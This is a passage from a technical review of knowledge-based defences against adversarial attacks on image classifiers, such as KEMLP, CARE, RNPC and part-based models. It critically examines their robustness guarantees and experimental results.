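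For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a stop sign?", let s∗ be the main classifier's answer, sᵢ the answers of the permissive detectors and sⱼ those of the preventative ones, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model is a factor graph, in which every satisfied rule multiplies the probability of an answer by a fixed amount. The logarithm of the odds in favour of "yes" is then

$$b+w_*(2s_*-1)+\sum_i w_i s_i-\sum_j w_j(1-s_j),$$

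where the w's are weights learned from data and b is a constant. A permissive detector adds to the odds when it finds its attribute and otherwise has no effect. A preventative detector lowers the odds when it fails to find its attribute.

Suppose an attacker makes the main classifier mistake a round speed limit sign for a stop sign. A permissive octagon rule doesn't help, because the detector finds no octagon, but a preventative rule does. If b is 0, w∗ is 2 and the preventative weight is 3, the log-odds of "stop sign" are 2 − 3 = −1, so its probability falls to 27% and the system rejects that label.

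Gürel and colleagues describe each detector by two rates. For a permissive detector, the truth rate α is how often it responds when the class is present, and the false rate ε is how often it responds when the class is absent. For a preventative detector, α is how often it correctly rules the class out, and ε is how often it wrongly does so. This ε is not the perturbation budget.

They prove that the best weight for a detector is at least

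$$\log\frac{\alpha(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon},$$

using the lowest α and the highest ε that the detector has on either clean or attacked inputs. A detector with rates of 0.95 and 0.05 on clean images, but 0.6 and 0.4 under attack, has a guaranteed weight of only 0.81. One that stays at 0.8 and 0.2 throughout has a guaranteed weight of 2.77. A mediocre detector can therefore be more useful than an excellent one if attacks don't affect it.

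### A guarantee that needs independent errors

One corollary shows how accuracy grows with the number of detectors. An attacker alters half of the inputs, and the main classifier gets every clean input right and every altered one wrong. The system has n detectors of each type, all with the same α and ε on clean and altered inputs. The two answers are equally common. According to the corollary, the weighted average of clean and robust accuracy is at least

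$$1-\exp\big(-2n(\alpha-\varepsilon)^2\big).$$

For α = 0.8, ε = 0.2 and n = 5, this gives at least 97.3%. But the proof doesn't support that figure, because it counts n votes when there are 2n, one for each detector. Correcting this halves the exponent and lowers the guarantee to 83.5%.

The system in this example reduces to a majority vote among ten detectors that are each right 80% of the time, so its real accuracy is easy to calculate. The vote is right 96.7% of the time and tied 2.6% of the time, so the printed bound holds only if enough ties are resolved correctly. With weaker detectors, the bound can fail however ties are resolved. For α = 0.6, ε = 0.4 and n = 100, the formula gives an error rate of at most 0.03%, but the vote is wrong about 0.2% of the time even without counting ties. The broader conclusion still holds, since accuracy approaches 100% as n grows.

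Clean accuracy also falls in this example. When half the inputs are altered, the main classifier is wrong as often as it is right, so its best weight is zero and the detectors decide alone. With ten detectors and ties split evenly, clean accuracy falls from 100% to 98.0% and robust accuracy rises from 0% to 98.0%, so the weighted average of the two almost doubles.

The theorem assumes that, for a given class, the detectors make independent errors on both clean and attacked inputs. This is a strong assumption, because every detector receives the same altered image. Suppose that on 10% of attacked images, one perturbation fools all ten detectors, and that on the rest each detector fails independently one time in nine. Each detector is still right 80% of the time, as before, but the vote's accuracy under attack drops to 89.8%, and adding detectors cannot raise it above 90%. If all the detectors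 always failed on the same images, the vote would be right 80% of the time, the same as a single detector.

Real attackers would look for a single perturbation that fools a majority of the detectors. To predict the system's robust accuracy, one would therefore need to know how often this is possible, as well as how often each detector fails when attacked separately.

A second theorem gives a condition under which KEMLP must have a higher weighted accuracy than its main classifier. The condition is hard to satisfy with few detectors. For the main classifier in the example, with α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, it holds only when n is at least 11, which means at least 22 detectors in all. The road-sign system has one rule of each type per class, so n = 1. At that size, even perfect detectors satisfy the condition only if the main classifier's weighted accuracy is below about 25%. The theorem covers yes-or-no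 tasks, and a system with several classes can also use the rules for the other classes as evidence. Still, the theorem gives little reason to expect the improvements on road signs, so the support for KEMLP comes from the experiments.

### Twelve kinds of road sign

Gürel and colleagues used 12 of the 43 classes in GTSRB, choosing common signs that look different from one another. This gave them 14,880 training images and 3,888 test images. Rules for all 43 classes would have needed many more detectors and much more engineering.

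Every class has one permissive and one preventative rule. The preventative rules all use features of the sign's border, such as its shape and colour. Six classes, including stop and yield, have a border that no other class shares, so their permissive rules also use the border. The other six need a permissive rule about the sign's content, such as the digits 50 or an arrow pointing left.

Each detector uses only part of the photograph. GrabCut, an older program that doesn't use a neural network, first separates the sign from its background. The system then keeps only the border pixels for a border detector, or extracts the outlines inside the sign for a content detector. A small neural network classifies the result. Gürel and colleagues trained the permissive detectors to avoid false alarms and the preventative ones to avoid missing their attribute, because those errors lead the corresponding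 rules to wrong conclusions.

This design makes the detectors different from the main classifier, but not from each other. They all depend on GrabCut, so a perturbation that makes GrabCut cut out the wrong region could spoil the input to all of them. Nearly all of them also have the same network design as the main classifier, and adversarial examples that fool one network often fool similar ones.

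The next table shows the results for 1,000-step PGD attacks on the main classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The number after "adversarial" is the training budget on the 0-to-255 scale. DOA is adversarial training against small altered rectangles, here 5 pixels wide.

| Main classifier | Clean, alone | Clean, with rules | Attacked, alone | Attacked, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 99.38% | 98.28% | 43.13% | 71.76% |
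| Adversarial, 4 | 97.94% | 97.89% | 68.85% | 79.58% |
| Adversarial, 8 | 93.72% | 96.79% | 71.76% | 81.58% |
| Adversarial, 16 | 84.54% | 94.68% | 71.89% | 85.55% |
| Adversarial, 32 | 74.74% | 91.46% | 65.61% | 83.23% |
| DOA | 97.43% | 97.45% | 28.76% | 67.98% |

Adding the rules to the vanilla classifier raised accuracy under attack by 28.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Mistakes on the clean test set nearly tripled, from about 24 to 67. None of the systems with rules matches the vanilla network's clean accuracy of 99.38%, so KEMLP doesn't avoid the trade-off if that means losing no clean accuracy.

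Combining detectors with rules looks better if the aim is to improve the trade-off. The vanilla classifier with rules and the network adversarially trained at 8/255 both scored 71.76% under attack, but the former had 4.6 points more clean accuracy. Rules also recovered much of the clean accuracy lost by adversarial training at large budgets. At 32/255, they raised it by 16.7 points, because detectors trained on ordinary images could correct a main classifier that had become poor at classifying them.

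Two things weaken the comparison. First, the adversarially trained baselines seem poor, since Gürel and colleagues retrained them for 3,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for the neural detectors. Second, KEMLP's most robust version has 94.68% clean accuracy and 85.55% accuracy under attack, both lower than the adversarially trained network of Singh and colleagues in the previous section achieved on all 43 classes. The longer attack on KEMLP's main classifier may account for part of the difference in robustness.

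The other weakness is how they chose the weights. The vanilla main classifier is almost perfect on clean training images, so ordinary training would give it nearly all the weight. To prevent this, they imitated attacks by randomly changing its answers on a share β of the training examples. They tried eleven values of β from 0 to 1 and reported the best results, using 0.8 for the attacks in the table and 0.2 for black-box attacks. Different weights should usually change a few answers, yet the clean accuracies they report for the two settings are identical for every main classifier, so it is unclear whether the clean and attacked results in each row come from the same system.

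The choice of β doesn't explain the whole improvement. With β fixed at 0.5, Gürel and colleagues report significant gains on more than 40 of the 46 attacks and corruptions they tried. A more serious problem is that they changed only the main classifier's answers during training, so the detectors kept their ordinary accuracy. The right weights depend on how reliable the detectors are under attack, and KEMLP may give them too much weight when an attacker targets them.

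### Which part the attacks targeted

The usual white-box attack follows the gradient through the complete model. Gürel and colleagues couldn't do this with KEMLP because GrabCut and some other steps have no usable gradient. For their white-box attack, they instead used the gradient of the main classifier alone and then ran the whole system on the altered image. The detectors also receive the perturbation, but it isn't designed to fool them, so it may affect a detector with a different task little more than random noise would.

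Testing this way nearly guarantees the independent errors that the theory assumes. It also makes the comparison with adversarial training unfair. Both systems scored 71.76%, but the attack on the adversarially trained network was designed with full knowledge of that network, while the attack on KEMLP ignored nearly all of its parts.

The appendix includes an attack on the whole pipeline. Gürel and colleagues labelled the training images with KEMLP's answers, trained a single network to imitate them, attacked that network and tested KEMLP on the resulting images. This black-box attack works only to the extent that the imitating network shares KEMLP's weaknesses. The table compares it with the white-box attack on the main classifier at 8/255. The gain is KEMLP's accuracy minus that of its main classifier alone on the same altered images, in percentage points.

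| Main classifier | KEMLP, white-box attack on classifier | Gain | KEMLP, black-box attack on pipeline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 71.76% | 28.63 | 76.18% | 15.66 |
| Adversarial, 4 | 79.58% | 10.73 | 89.61% | 1.29 |
| Adversarial, 8 | 81.58% | 9.82 | 89.40% | 2.29 |
| Adversarial, 16 | 85.55% | 13.66 | 86.37% | 4.91 |
| Adversarial, 32 | 83.23% | 17.62 | 81.74% | 9.39 |

In four of the five rows, the attack on the whole pipeline did less harm than the attack on one component. An attacker who knew the complete system could always choose the more harmful of the two, so the higher scores show that the black-box attack is weak rather than that KEMLP resists attacks on all its parts. The gains are also much smaller, only 1 to 2 points for the networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255. At an attack budget of 32/255, adding rules slightly lowered the accuracy of the networks trained at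 16/255 and 32/255.

Gürel and colleagues take the similar trends under black-box attacks as a sign that the robustness doesn't come only from gradient masking. That inference is reasonable for the main classifier. But the experiments didn't include an adaptive attack, which would optimise a perturbation against the main classifier and the detectors together.

Tests without an attacker avoid this problem. Of 15 ordinary image corruptions, three lowered the vanilla classifier's accuracy by more than 10 points. Adding rules raised its accuracy from 57.61% to 72.43% on images with altered contrast, from 85.52% to 89.58% with altered brightness, and from 76.23% to 78.14% in artificial fog. The detectors therefore contribute information that the main classifier misses, and they help when the disturbance isn't aimed at any part of the system.

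### Stickers on stop signs

The largest improvement came in a test of physical attacks, in which patterned stickers on a stop sign make a classifier misclassify it. Adding rules to the vanilla classifier raised its accuracy on these images from 5% to 87.5%, and clean accuracy stayed at 100%.

The test used only 40 stop signs, so each image counts for 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy under attack rose from 2 correct images to 35, which is far too large a rise to be chance, though the 95% confidence interval for the 87.5% runs from about 73% to 96%. The sample is much less informative about clean accuracy. A system with a true accuracy of 92% on ordinary stop signs would get all 40 right about 4% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 98% would do so 45% of the time. The result therefore can't rule out a loss of a point or two, like the one in the larger test.

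Stop signs are also the best case for KEMLP, because they are the only octagonal signs and the stickers leave their outline intact. The stickers were designed in earlier work to fool the same main classifier, and Gürel and colleagues added them to the pictures digitally. An attacker who knew about the octagon detector could place something along the edge of the sign instead.

Without rules, the DOA network scored 90% on the images with stickers, slightly better than the vanilla classifier with rules, but it got 2 of the 40 clean images wrong. With rules added, it got all 40 right both with and without stickers. This is the best result in the study on both measures, and it suggests that rules and adversarial training can complement each other, at least against an attack that ignores the rules.

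### A separate guarantee for every detector

Certified defences avoid the problem of choosing the right attack. Several successors to KEMLP use a Markov logic network, which assigns a probability to every combination of yes-or-no statements, such as "this is a stop sign" and "this is an octagon". Each rule has a weight, and a combination is more probable the greater the total weight of the rules it satisfies. The detectors also output confidence scores, not just a yes or no.

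With one main classifier, one octagon detector and the rule "an octagon means a stop sign", the probability of a stop sign is

$$P=\frac{m\,e^{w}}{m\,e^{w}+(1-m)\big[(1-s)\,e^{w}+s\big]}.$$

Here m is the main classifier's confidence in "stop sign", s is the detector's confidence in "octagon", and w is the weight of the rule.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues derived the first robustness certificate for such a network in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2022). Their system, the sensing-reasoning pipeline, uses randomized smoothing to find the range in which each detector's confidence must stay under any allowed perturbation. It then calculates how far the final probability could move if every confidence varied within its range.

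For example, suppose the noise level σ is 0.5 and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The attacker could lower the main classifier's smoothed confidence in "stop sign" from 0.80 to 0.44, so the classifier can't certify that label at this radius on its own. An octagon detector's confidence could fall from 0.95 to 0.74. If the rule has a weight of 3, putting both worst values into the formula gives "stop sign" a probability of 72%, so the combined system can certify it.

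This argument works even if the detectors' errors aren't independent, because each range holds for every allowed perturbation, including one that harms all the detectors at once. But as with interval bound propagation, the certificate can be too pessimistic, because the calculation combines the detectors' worst values even when they require different perturbations.

The repository *Sensing Reasoning Pipeline* contains code for five experiments, covering road signs, stock news, primate photographs (PrimateNet), images of words (Word50) and handwritten digits. Yang and colleagues report significantly better certified robustness than the leading earlier methods, but two of the main results depend on important assumptions about the attacker. In the 2020 version of the paper, the main PrimateNet result assumes that the attacker can affect only half of the detectors. That assumption fails if all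 the detectors look at the same photograph. The main stock-news result lets the attacker affect all the detectors, but it limits how much their confidences can change, not how many words the attacker can replace. A guarantee about altered text would also require proving a limit on how much each confidence can change when the words change.

### Certifying the whole system at once

Markov logic networks become slow as the number of statements grows. With 50 yes-or-no statements, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations to consider. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the exact calculation with a graph network, a neural network in which each statement is a node and each rule connects the nodes it mentions. Training alternates between fitting the graph network to the logic network and adjusting the rules' weights. Prediction time then grows only in proportion to the number of rules.

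CARE's certificate is also simpler. It applies randomized smoothing to the whole system, treating the main classifier, detectors and graph network as one base classifier. Each noisy copy of the image goes through all of them and produces one vote for a class. The certificate therefore covers every detector, needs no assumption about how their errors are related, and avoids combining separate worst cases. It stays valid even if the graph network imitates the logic badly, because the votes come from the system that actually runs, but fewer images may then receive a certificate.

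Zhang and colleagues' rules for AwA2, a set of animal photographs, use attributes of each species, such as fur, and the hierarchy of animal categories. The rules for Word50 use the position of each letter in a list of known words, and those for road signs use the shape and content of each sign. The malware rules link features of PDF files that are typical of harmful or harmless documents. The attack budget for malware is the number of features the attacker may change (ℓ0), and for the other datasets it is an ℓ2 radius.

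| Dataset | Budget | Best earlier method, certified | CARE, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | ℓ2, 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Word50, whole words | ℓ2, 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| GTSRB | ℓ2, 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| PDF malware | ℓ0, 7 | 22.6% | 54.5% |

The improvement is very large for words but very small for road signs. A likely reason is that the letters in a word are redundant. Suppose a system reads each letter of a five-letter word correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It reads all five correctly only 33% of the time, but if any three correct letters are enough to identify the word on the list, it can identify the word 94% of the time.

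The ℓ2 budget may help too, because the letters occupy different parts of the image and an attacker has to divide the budget between them. Spreading a budget of 0.5 evenly over three letters leaves 0.29 for each. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by the full amount, so it doesn't have to be divided. Rules that combine evidence from different places could therefore help less against ℓ∞ attacks than these results suggest.

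On GTSRB, the earlier method already certified 83.3% of images, and adding a full set of detectors and rules raised that by only 1.1 points. The allowed change to each image is also small. An ℓ2 change of 0.4, spread evenly over a 32×32 colour image, alters each value by less than 2/255.

These results are good evidence that knowledge can improve certified accuracy, but they are less informative about clean accuracy. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so CARE's clean accuracy on GTSRB must be at least 84.4%. Vanilla networks score about 99% on this dataset, so CARE could have lost anywhere from zero to nearly 15 points of clean accuracy. Smoothing usually reduces clean accuracy somewhat, and a rule can recover an attribute only if some detector still recognises it despite the noise.

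Zhang and colleagues argue that the rules matter, not only the number of networks, because combining more models without knowledge improves robustness only marginally. But an ensemble of ordinary classifiers also lacks the extra labels, such as which animals have fur, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the 25.8-point gain on AwA2 depends on the rules.

### Guarantees for sets of answers

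*COLEP* (2024) applies detectors and rules to conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible classes instead of one. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set a threshold so that the set contains the correct class at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. An attack can break this guarantee because altered images no longer resemble the held-out ones.

COLEP first adjusts the class probabilities using several probabilistic circuits, models that can calculate the effect of the rules exactly without listing every combination. It then finds lower and upper limits on the adjusted probabilities under a bounded perturbation, so the limits cover the whole calculation, including the reasoning step. COLEP uses these limits to build a larger set of classes that allows for the attack. As a simplified example, suppose the usual set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.20,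 and an attacker can lower any probability by at most 0.08. Including every class with a probability of at least 0.12 ensures that the attack can't remove a class from the original set.

A guarantee of this kind doesn't measure the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. A system could meet it by always returning all 43 kinds of road sign, which would not help a driver identify the sign. Judging whether the rules help requires comparing set sizes at the same guaranteed rate, on both clean and attacked images.

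## Does predicting attributes or parts first avoid the trade-off?

Some classifiers first identify an object's attributes or parts, then choose a class from those alone. On ImageNet photographs with labelled parts, one such model had 11.8 points higher clean accuracy than an ordinary network after similar adversarial training, and slightly higher robust accuracy. However, it had learned from extra labels, and a less robust network still had higher clean accuracy on the same photographs. An attribute-based model designed to correct errors lost almost no clean accuracy on road signs, but the task was much simplified, and the error correction added little robustness there.

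### Attacks on concepts

Researchers call a classifier that works from attributes in this way a concept bottleneck model, and call the attributes concepts. The step from concepts to class is usually linear, so people can see how much each concept contributed to the answer. Unlike the factor-graph pipelines in the previous section, the model has no main classifier that uses the whole image and could override a wrong concept.

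An attacker can target either the predicted concepts or the predicted class. Sinha, Huai and colleagues were the first to study such attacks on the input image, in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022), according to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025). Their attacks made models miss concepts that were present or report ones that were absent. They used adversarial training as a defence to keep the predicted concepts stable.

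Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, attacked models' class predictions and found concept bottleneck models more robust than standard image networks, especially when they trained the concept predictor before the class predictor. But standard networks normally learn from class labels alone, so the concept labels may explain the difference better than the bottleneck does. *Feature Averaging* (2024) reports, from theory and experiments, that more detailed labels can improve robust classification.

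*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) found no general robustness advantage for bottleneck models. It used bird pictures made by an image generator and ran the attack through the whole system, including the generator. The bottleneck model was more robust than a standard one when the attack changed the generator's internal code for a picture, but less robust when it changed the concepts. With randomized smoothing, the bottleneck model did no better than the standard one in either case.

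### Attributes as an error-correcting code

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, accept that attacks will change some attributes and try to recover the right class anyway. They start from the neural probabilistic circuit (NPC), a bottleneck model whose attributes can have several values, such as the colour of a sign. Neural networks give a probability for each value of each attribute. A probabilistic circuit, which models how attributes and classes occur together, then gives the class probabilities for every combination of attributes. The prediction is a weighted average,

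$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_a P(a\mid x)\,P(y\mid a),$$

where a runs over all the combinations and P(a|x) is the product of the separate attribute probabilities.

In the paper's example, a no-entry sign is red and circular with a slash. If an attack makes the sign look blue to the network, most of the weight moves to "blue, circle, slash". The circuit may give very little support to "no entry" for that combination, so one wrong attribute can change the answer.

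The robust version, RNPC, has the same networks and circuit but treats the valid combinations like codewords in an error-correcting code. Suppose one class has the attributes (0, 0, 0) and another has (2, 2, 2). If an attack turns (0, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0), the result is one change away from the right class and two away from the wrong one, so RNPC counts it towards the right class. If the attack also changes a second attribute, giving (2, 2, 0), the result is closer to the wrong class and RNPC can't correct it.

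Let d be the smallest number of attributes in which combinations from different classes differ. The number of wrong attributes that RNPC can repair, called the radius, is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{d-1}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A distance of 3 or 4 allows one repair and a distance of 5 allows two, while a distance of 1 or 2 allows none.

RNPC applies this idea to probabilities. Let V_c be the common combinations that belong to class c, and let N_c be those combinations together with the rare ones within r changes of them. The score of class y is

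$$\Phi(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(a\in N_c\mid x)\sum_{a\in V_c}P(y\mid a).$$

In the example with three attributes, suppose the networks give each correct value a probability of 0.99, and an attack lowers one of these to 0.05. The combinations near (0, 0, 0) still have a total probability of 98.1%. If the attack lowers two of them to 0.05, the total falls to 9.7%.

### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and Zhao measure how far an attack moves the class probabilities by total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They prove that the change in NPC's class probabilities can't exceed the sum of the changes in the separate attributes. They conclude that adding the circuit doesn't reduce robustness. The same is true of any second step that averages fixed class probabilities over the attribute combinations, including a simple lookup table. The bound is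 also uninformative once an attack completely flips one attribute, because it is then already 1, the largest change possible.

Their theorem comparing NPC with RNPC has a more serious problem. It assumes that no allowed perturbation can change an attribute's probabilities by more than a factor of eᵗ, a condition known as differential privacy. The probability p of a combination of K attributes can then change by at most αp, where α = e^{Kt} − 1. The theorem limits RNPC's sensitivity to α, and NPC's to α times half the number of combinations. Five digits have 100,000 combinations, so NPC's limit is 50,000 times as large.

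This difference comes from a loose step in the proof, which replaces αp with α before adding up the combinations. Since the probabilities p add up to 1, keeping them in the sum gives a limit of α/2 for NPC, which is lower than the limit for RNPC. The proof also includes an example where both of its limits are reached, but the example gives probability to a combination that had none before, which the privacy condition forbids. The theorem therefore doesn't show that RNPC is more robust than NPC.

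Another theorem concerns the clean performance that RNPC gives up. Even with perfect networks and a perfect circuit, RNPC replaces the class probabilities of each combination with an average over its class. If one combination indicates a class with certainty and another in the same set does so 60% of the time, RNPC gives a probability of 80% for both. Chen and Zhao prove that the average distance from the true class probabilities is at most

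$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_c\,d_{TV}\big(\bar P_c(Y),\,P(Y\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where P̄_c is the average of the true class probabilities over the combinations in V_c, and d_TV is the total variation.

The maximum in this bound includes the wrong classes. For an unmistakable stop sign, the average for speed limit signs gives "stop sign" a probability of zero, so the total variation is 1. The bound is therefore 1 whenever the attributes determine the class, so it doesn't limit the loss. It is also only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that RNPC must lose any clean accuracy.

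### Results on restricted datasets

In the experiments, the loss of clean accuracy was close to zero. MNIST-Add3 and MNIST-Add5 contain images of three or five handwritten digits, and the task is to add them. CelebA-Syn contains synthetic faces with eight attributes, and GTSRB-Sub contains road signs described by colour, shape, symbol and text.

| Dataset | Distance d | Radius r | Clean, NPC | Clean, RNPC |
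|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add3 | 3 | 1 | 99.32% | 99.37% |
| MNIST-Add5 | 5 | 2 | 99.40% | 99.51% |
| CelebA-Syn | 4 | 1 | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| GTSRB-Sub | 3 | 1 | 99.57% | 99.49% |

GTSRB-Sub has 2,761 test images, so the difference there amounts to two more mistakes, 14 instead of 12.

The main attack used 50 steps of PGD to change one attribute at a time. On MNIST-Add5, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11 (about 28/255), NPC's accuracy fell below 40% while RNPC's stayed above 80%. On CelebA-Syn, both were very robust and did about equally well.

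The MNIST-Add5 result depends on how Chen and Zhao built the dataset. To keep the classes apart, they used only ten of the 100,000 possible combinations of five digits, and no two of the ten have the same digit in the same position. Any one digit therefore identifies the whole combination and its sum, so when the attack targets one digit, the other four still identify the sum. If every combination were allowed, changing a single digit would change the sum, so the distance between classes would be 1 and RNPC could not correct any errors.

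RNPC led the best other model by 37 points when the attack targeted two digits of MNIST-Add5. The lead tended to shrink once the number of attacked digits exceeded the radius. All the attacks in the study, including those in its appendices, target attributes rather than the final class. An attacker who wants a wrong sum would look for the set of digits easiest to change together, so these results don't give a reliable upper bound on robust accuracy.

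NPC and the two other bottleneck models in the study learned from the same attribute labels as RNPC, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But none of the baselines was an ordinary classifier or a network adversarially trained on both attributes and classes. The experiments therefore show that RNPC improves on other bottleneck models, but they don't show that it avoids losing clean accuracy relative to an ordinary classifier.

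### Why road signs are harder

On the full GTSRB, the distance between classes is 1 and the radius is 0, because some signs differ in only one attribute. Chen and Zhao increased the distance to 3 by keeping 29 of the 43 classes and merging them into four groups. One group contains all eight speed limits, so a car's classifier could identify a speed limit sign but not the limit on it.

Even on this easier task, RNPC and NPC had similar accuracy under attack. Both beat the other bottleneck models at small perturbation budgets, but their advantage shrank as the budget grew. This is probably because the networks hadn't learned to recognise the attributes separately. Every diamond-shaped sign in the dataset is white, so a network can infer colour from shape, and a perturbation that disguises the shape then also changes the predicted colour. Attacking any single attribute sharply reduced accuracy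 on the others, but RNPC can correct only one error on this dataset.

Adversarially training the attribute networks, with attacks on a randomly chosen attribute, weakened this effect and made both NPC and RNPC more robust. But the clean accuracies in the table above are for networks without adversarial training, so they don't reflect any loss of clean accuracy from that training.

Chen and Zhao suggest increasing the distance by repeating attributes or adding new ones. Counting the text on a sign three times would raise the distance between a 30 and an 80 limit from 1 to 3. But if all three copies come from the same network, a perturbation that causes an error in one will cause the same error in the others. New attributes could help if they depend on different evidence, though someone would have to label them.

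### A radius that covers every combination

RNPC can also run with a radius other than the one the formula gives. On MNIST-Add5, Chen and Zhao tried every value from 0 to 5. Clean accuracy was nearly perfect from 0 to 4, and accuracy under attack was highest at 2. At a radius of 5, both fell to 29.9%.

With five attributes, every combination is within five changes of every other, so N_c contains all 100,000 combinations for every class. The probability P(a ∈ N_c | x) is then 1 for every image, so the model always gives the same answer and no perturbation can change it. Three of the ten digit combinations in the dataset add up to 26, more than any other sum, so the model probably always answers 26 and is right about three times in ten.

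This is the same extreme as the constant classifier in Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating intervals. But raising the radius from 0 to 2 made the model more robust with no visible loss of clean accuracy, as one would expect when the attributes repeat the same information several times.

### Part-based models

A part-based model finds the regions of an image that show parts such as a head, a leg or a wheel, rather than predicting a few attributes. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2022), one network assigns every pixel to a part or to the background, and a tiny second network chooses the class from the resulting map. In one version, the second network receives only five numbers for each part: a confidence score, two coordinates for its centre and two measures of its spread. The system has 26.7 million parameters, compared with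 25.6 million for the ResNet-50 baseline.

They trained both stages together, with one loss for wrong parts and another for the wrong class. The table compares the five-number version with ResNet-50 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The Cityscapes task is to tell people from vehicles, and the PASCAL-Part task has five classes. "Adversarial" means training against PGD. For TRADES, they chose settings that gave the part model at least the baseline's clean accuracy.

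| Dataset and training | Clean, ResNet-50 | Clean, part model | Attacked, ResNet-50 | Attacked, part model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-ImageNet, adversarial | 74.7% | 86.5% | 37.7% | 39.2% |
| Part-ImageNet, TRADES | 90.6% | 90.8% | 7.7% | 24.1% |
| Cityscapes, adversarial | 79.5% | 94.2% | 68.4% | 69.9% |
| Cityscapes, TRADES | 96.7% | 97.1% | 52.5% | 63.0% |
| PASCAL-Part, adversarial | 47.1% | 52.2% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
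| PASCAL-Part, TRADES | 80.2% | 88.5% | 12.6% | 29.5% |

The part model has higher clean and robust accuracy than ResNet-50 in every row, so its frontier is better, but it still has a trade-off. On Part-ImageNet, moving from the TRADES version to the adversarially trained one raises robust accuracy by 15.1 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3. On PASCAL-Part, a 9-point gain in robust accuracy comes with a 36-point drop in clean accuracy.

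The ResNet-50 baseline learned from class labels only. To separate the effect of the part labels from that of the design, Sitawarin and colleagues adversarially trained the same part model on Part-ImageNet without part labels, and it reached 78.1% clean accuracy and 39.9% robust accuracy. Adding the part labels raised clean accuracy by 8.4 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.7. Most of the improvement in clean accuracy over the baseline came from the part labels, and the small improvement in robust accuracy came from the design or its training. An ordinary network that learned to predict parts as an extra task might have gained as much, so the result is weak evidence for making the class depend on the parts alone.

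Part labels can take much less work to make than full outlines. On Part-ImageNet, a similar model trained with a box around each part reached 84.1% clean accuracy, and one trained with a single point at each part's centre reached 82.6%. Both had 39.7% robust accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues also got almost the same results after discarding 90% of the part labels and using another network to fill them in.

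Their robustness figures are more trustworthy than those for RNPC, because every step of the system has a usable gradient and the attacks targeted the final class. They also designed attacks that first corrupted the map of parts. Some of these were stronger than ordinary PGD, but none was stronger than AutoAttack.

The maps also show that successful attacks usually left the outline of each part intact but changed the kind of object it belonged to, so a dog's leg might be labeled a cat's leg. Because each part label includes the object's class, an attack can change all the labels to the same wrong class. The parts then don't provide independent evidence that could correct the error.

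### Recognition by components

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, add explicit rules about how parts fit together. Their system, ROCK, finds the parts and then checks which ones touch. A bird's head, for example, should touch its torso. The score for class c is

$$S_c=\frac{\sum_r N_r\,\mathbf 1[r\text{ is satisfied}]\,P_r}{\sum_r N_r},$$

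where r runs over the rules for that class, N_r is how often the two parts touch in the training images, and P_r adds up the network's confidence over the pixels of both parts. If heads touch torsos in 300 training images and wings touch torsos in 100, the head rule has three times the weight of the wing rule. An attack that hides only the wing then leaves most of the bird's score intact.

Without adversarial training, ROCK lost no clean accuracy compared with an ordinary network of nearly the same design. On Pascal-Part-C, which has ten classes, it scored 80.7%, compared with the ordinary network's 80.0%. Under an adapted version of AutoAttack, it scored 23.3% against 3.9%, but with perturbations limited to only 1/255. At 2/255, its accuracy fell to 5.7%. With a pre-trained transformer as the underlying network, adding ROCK lowered clean accuracy on this dataset from 91.9% to 89.4%.

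*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) warns that ROCK's robustness may be overestimated because its rule check has no gradient, which makes it difficult to test. Li and colleagues designed five adaptive attacks, four against the map of parts and one against the score with the rule check left out. They report accuracy under the single attack that lowered it most overall. A stricter test would count an image as robust only if it survived every attack, as AutoAttack does.

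They also tried attacks that use only the model's outputs, which make ROCK look much more robust than it is. Under one of them, ROCK kept 52.3% accuracy on Pascal-Part-C at 8/255. The adapted AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 5.7% at only 2/255, so the true accuracy at 8/255 is at most 5.7%.

Adversarial training made ROCK robust at the usual budget but also brought back the usual loss of clean accuracy. The next table compares ROCK with the ordinary network of similar design, both trained with an improved form of TRADES. PartImageNet-C has 125 classes, and the last column shows results under the adapted AutoAttack at 8/255.

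| Dataset and model | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-Part-C, ordinary network | 80.0% | 72.4% | 25.1% |
| Pascal-Part-C, ROCK | 80.7% | 73.4% | 31.7% |
| PartImageNet-C, ordinary network | 66.3% | 53.5% | 9.7% |
| PartImageNet-C, ROCK | 66.7% | 54.5% | 17.3% |

Adversarial training lowered ROCK's clean accuracy by 7.3 points on Pascal-Part-C and 12.2 on PartImageNet-C, compared with 7.6 and 12.8 for the ordinary network. The losses were nearly the same, but ROCK got 7 to 8 points more robust accuracy than the ordinary network, which again had no part labels.

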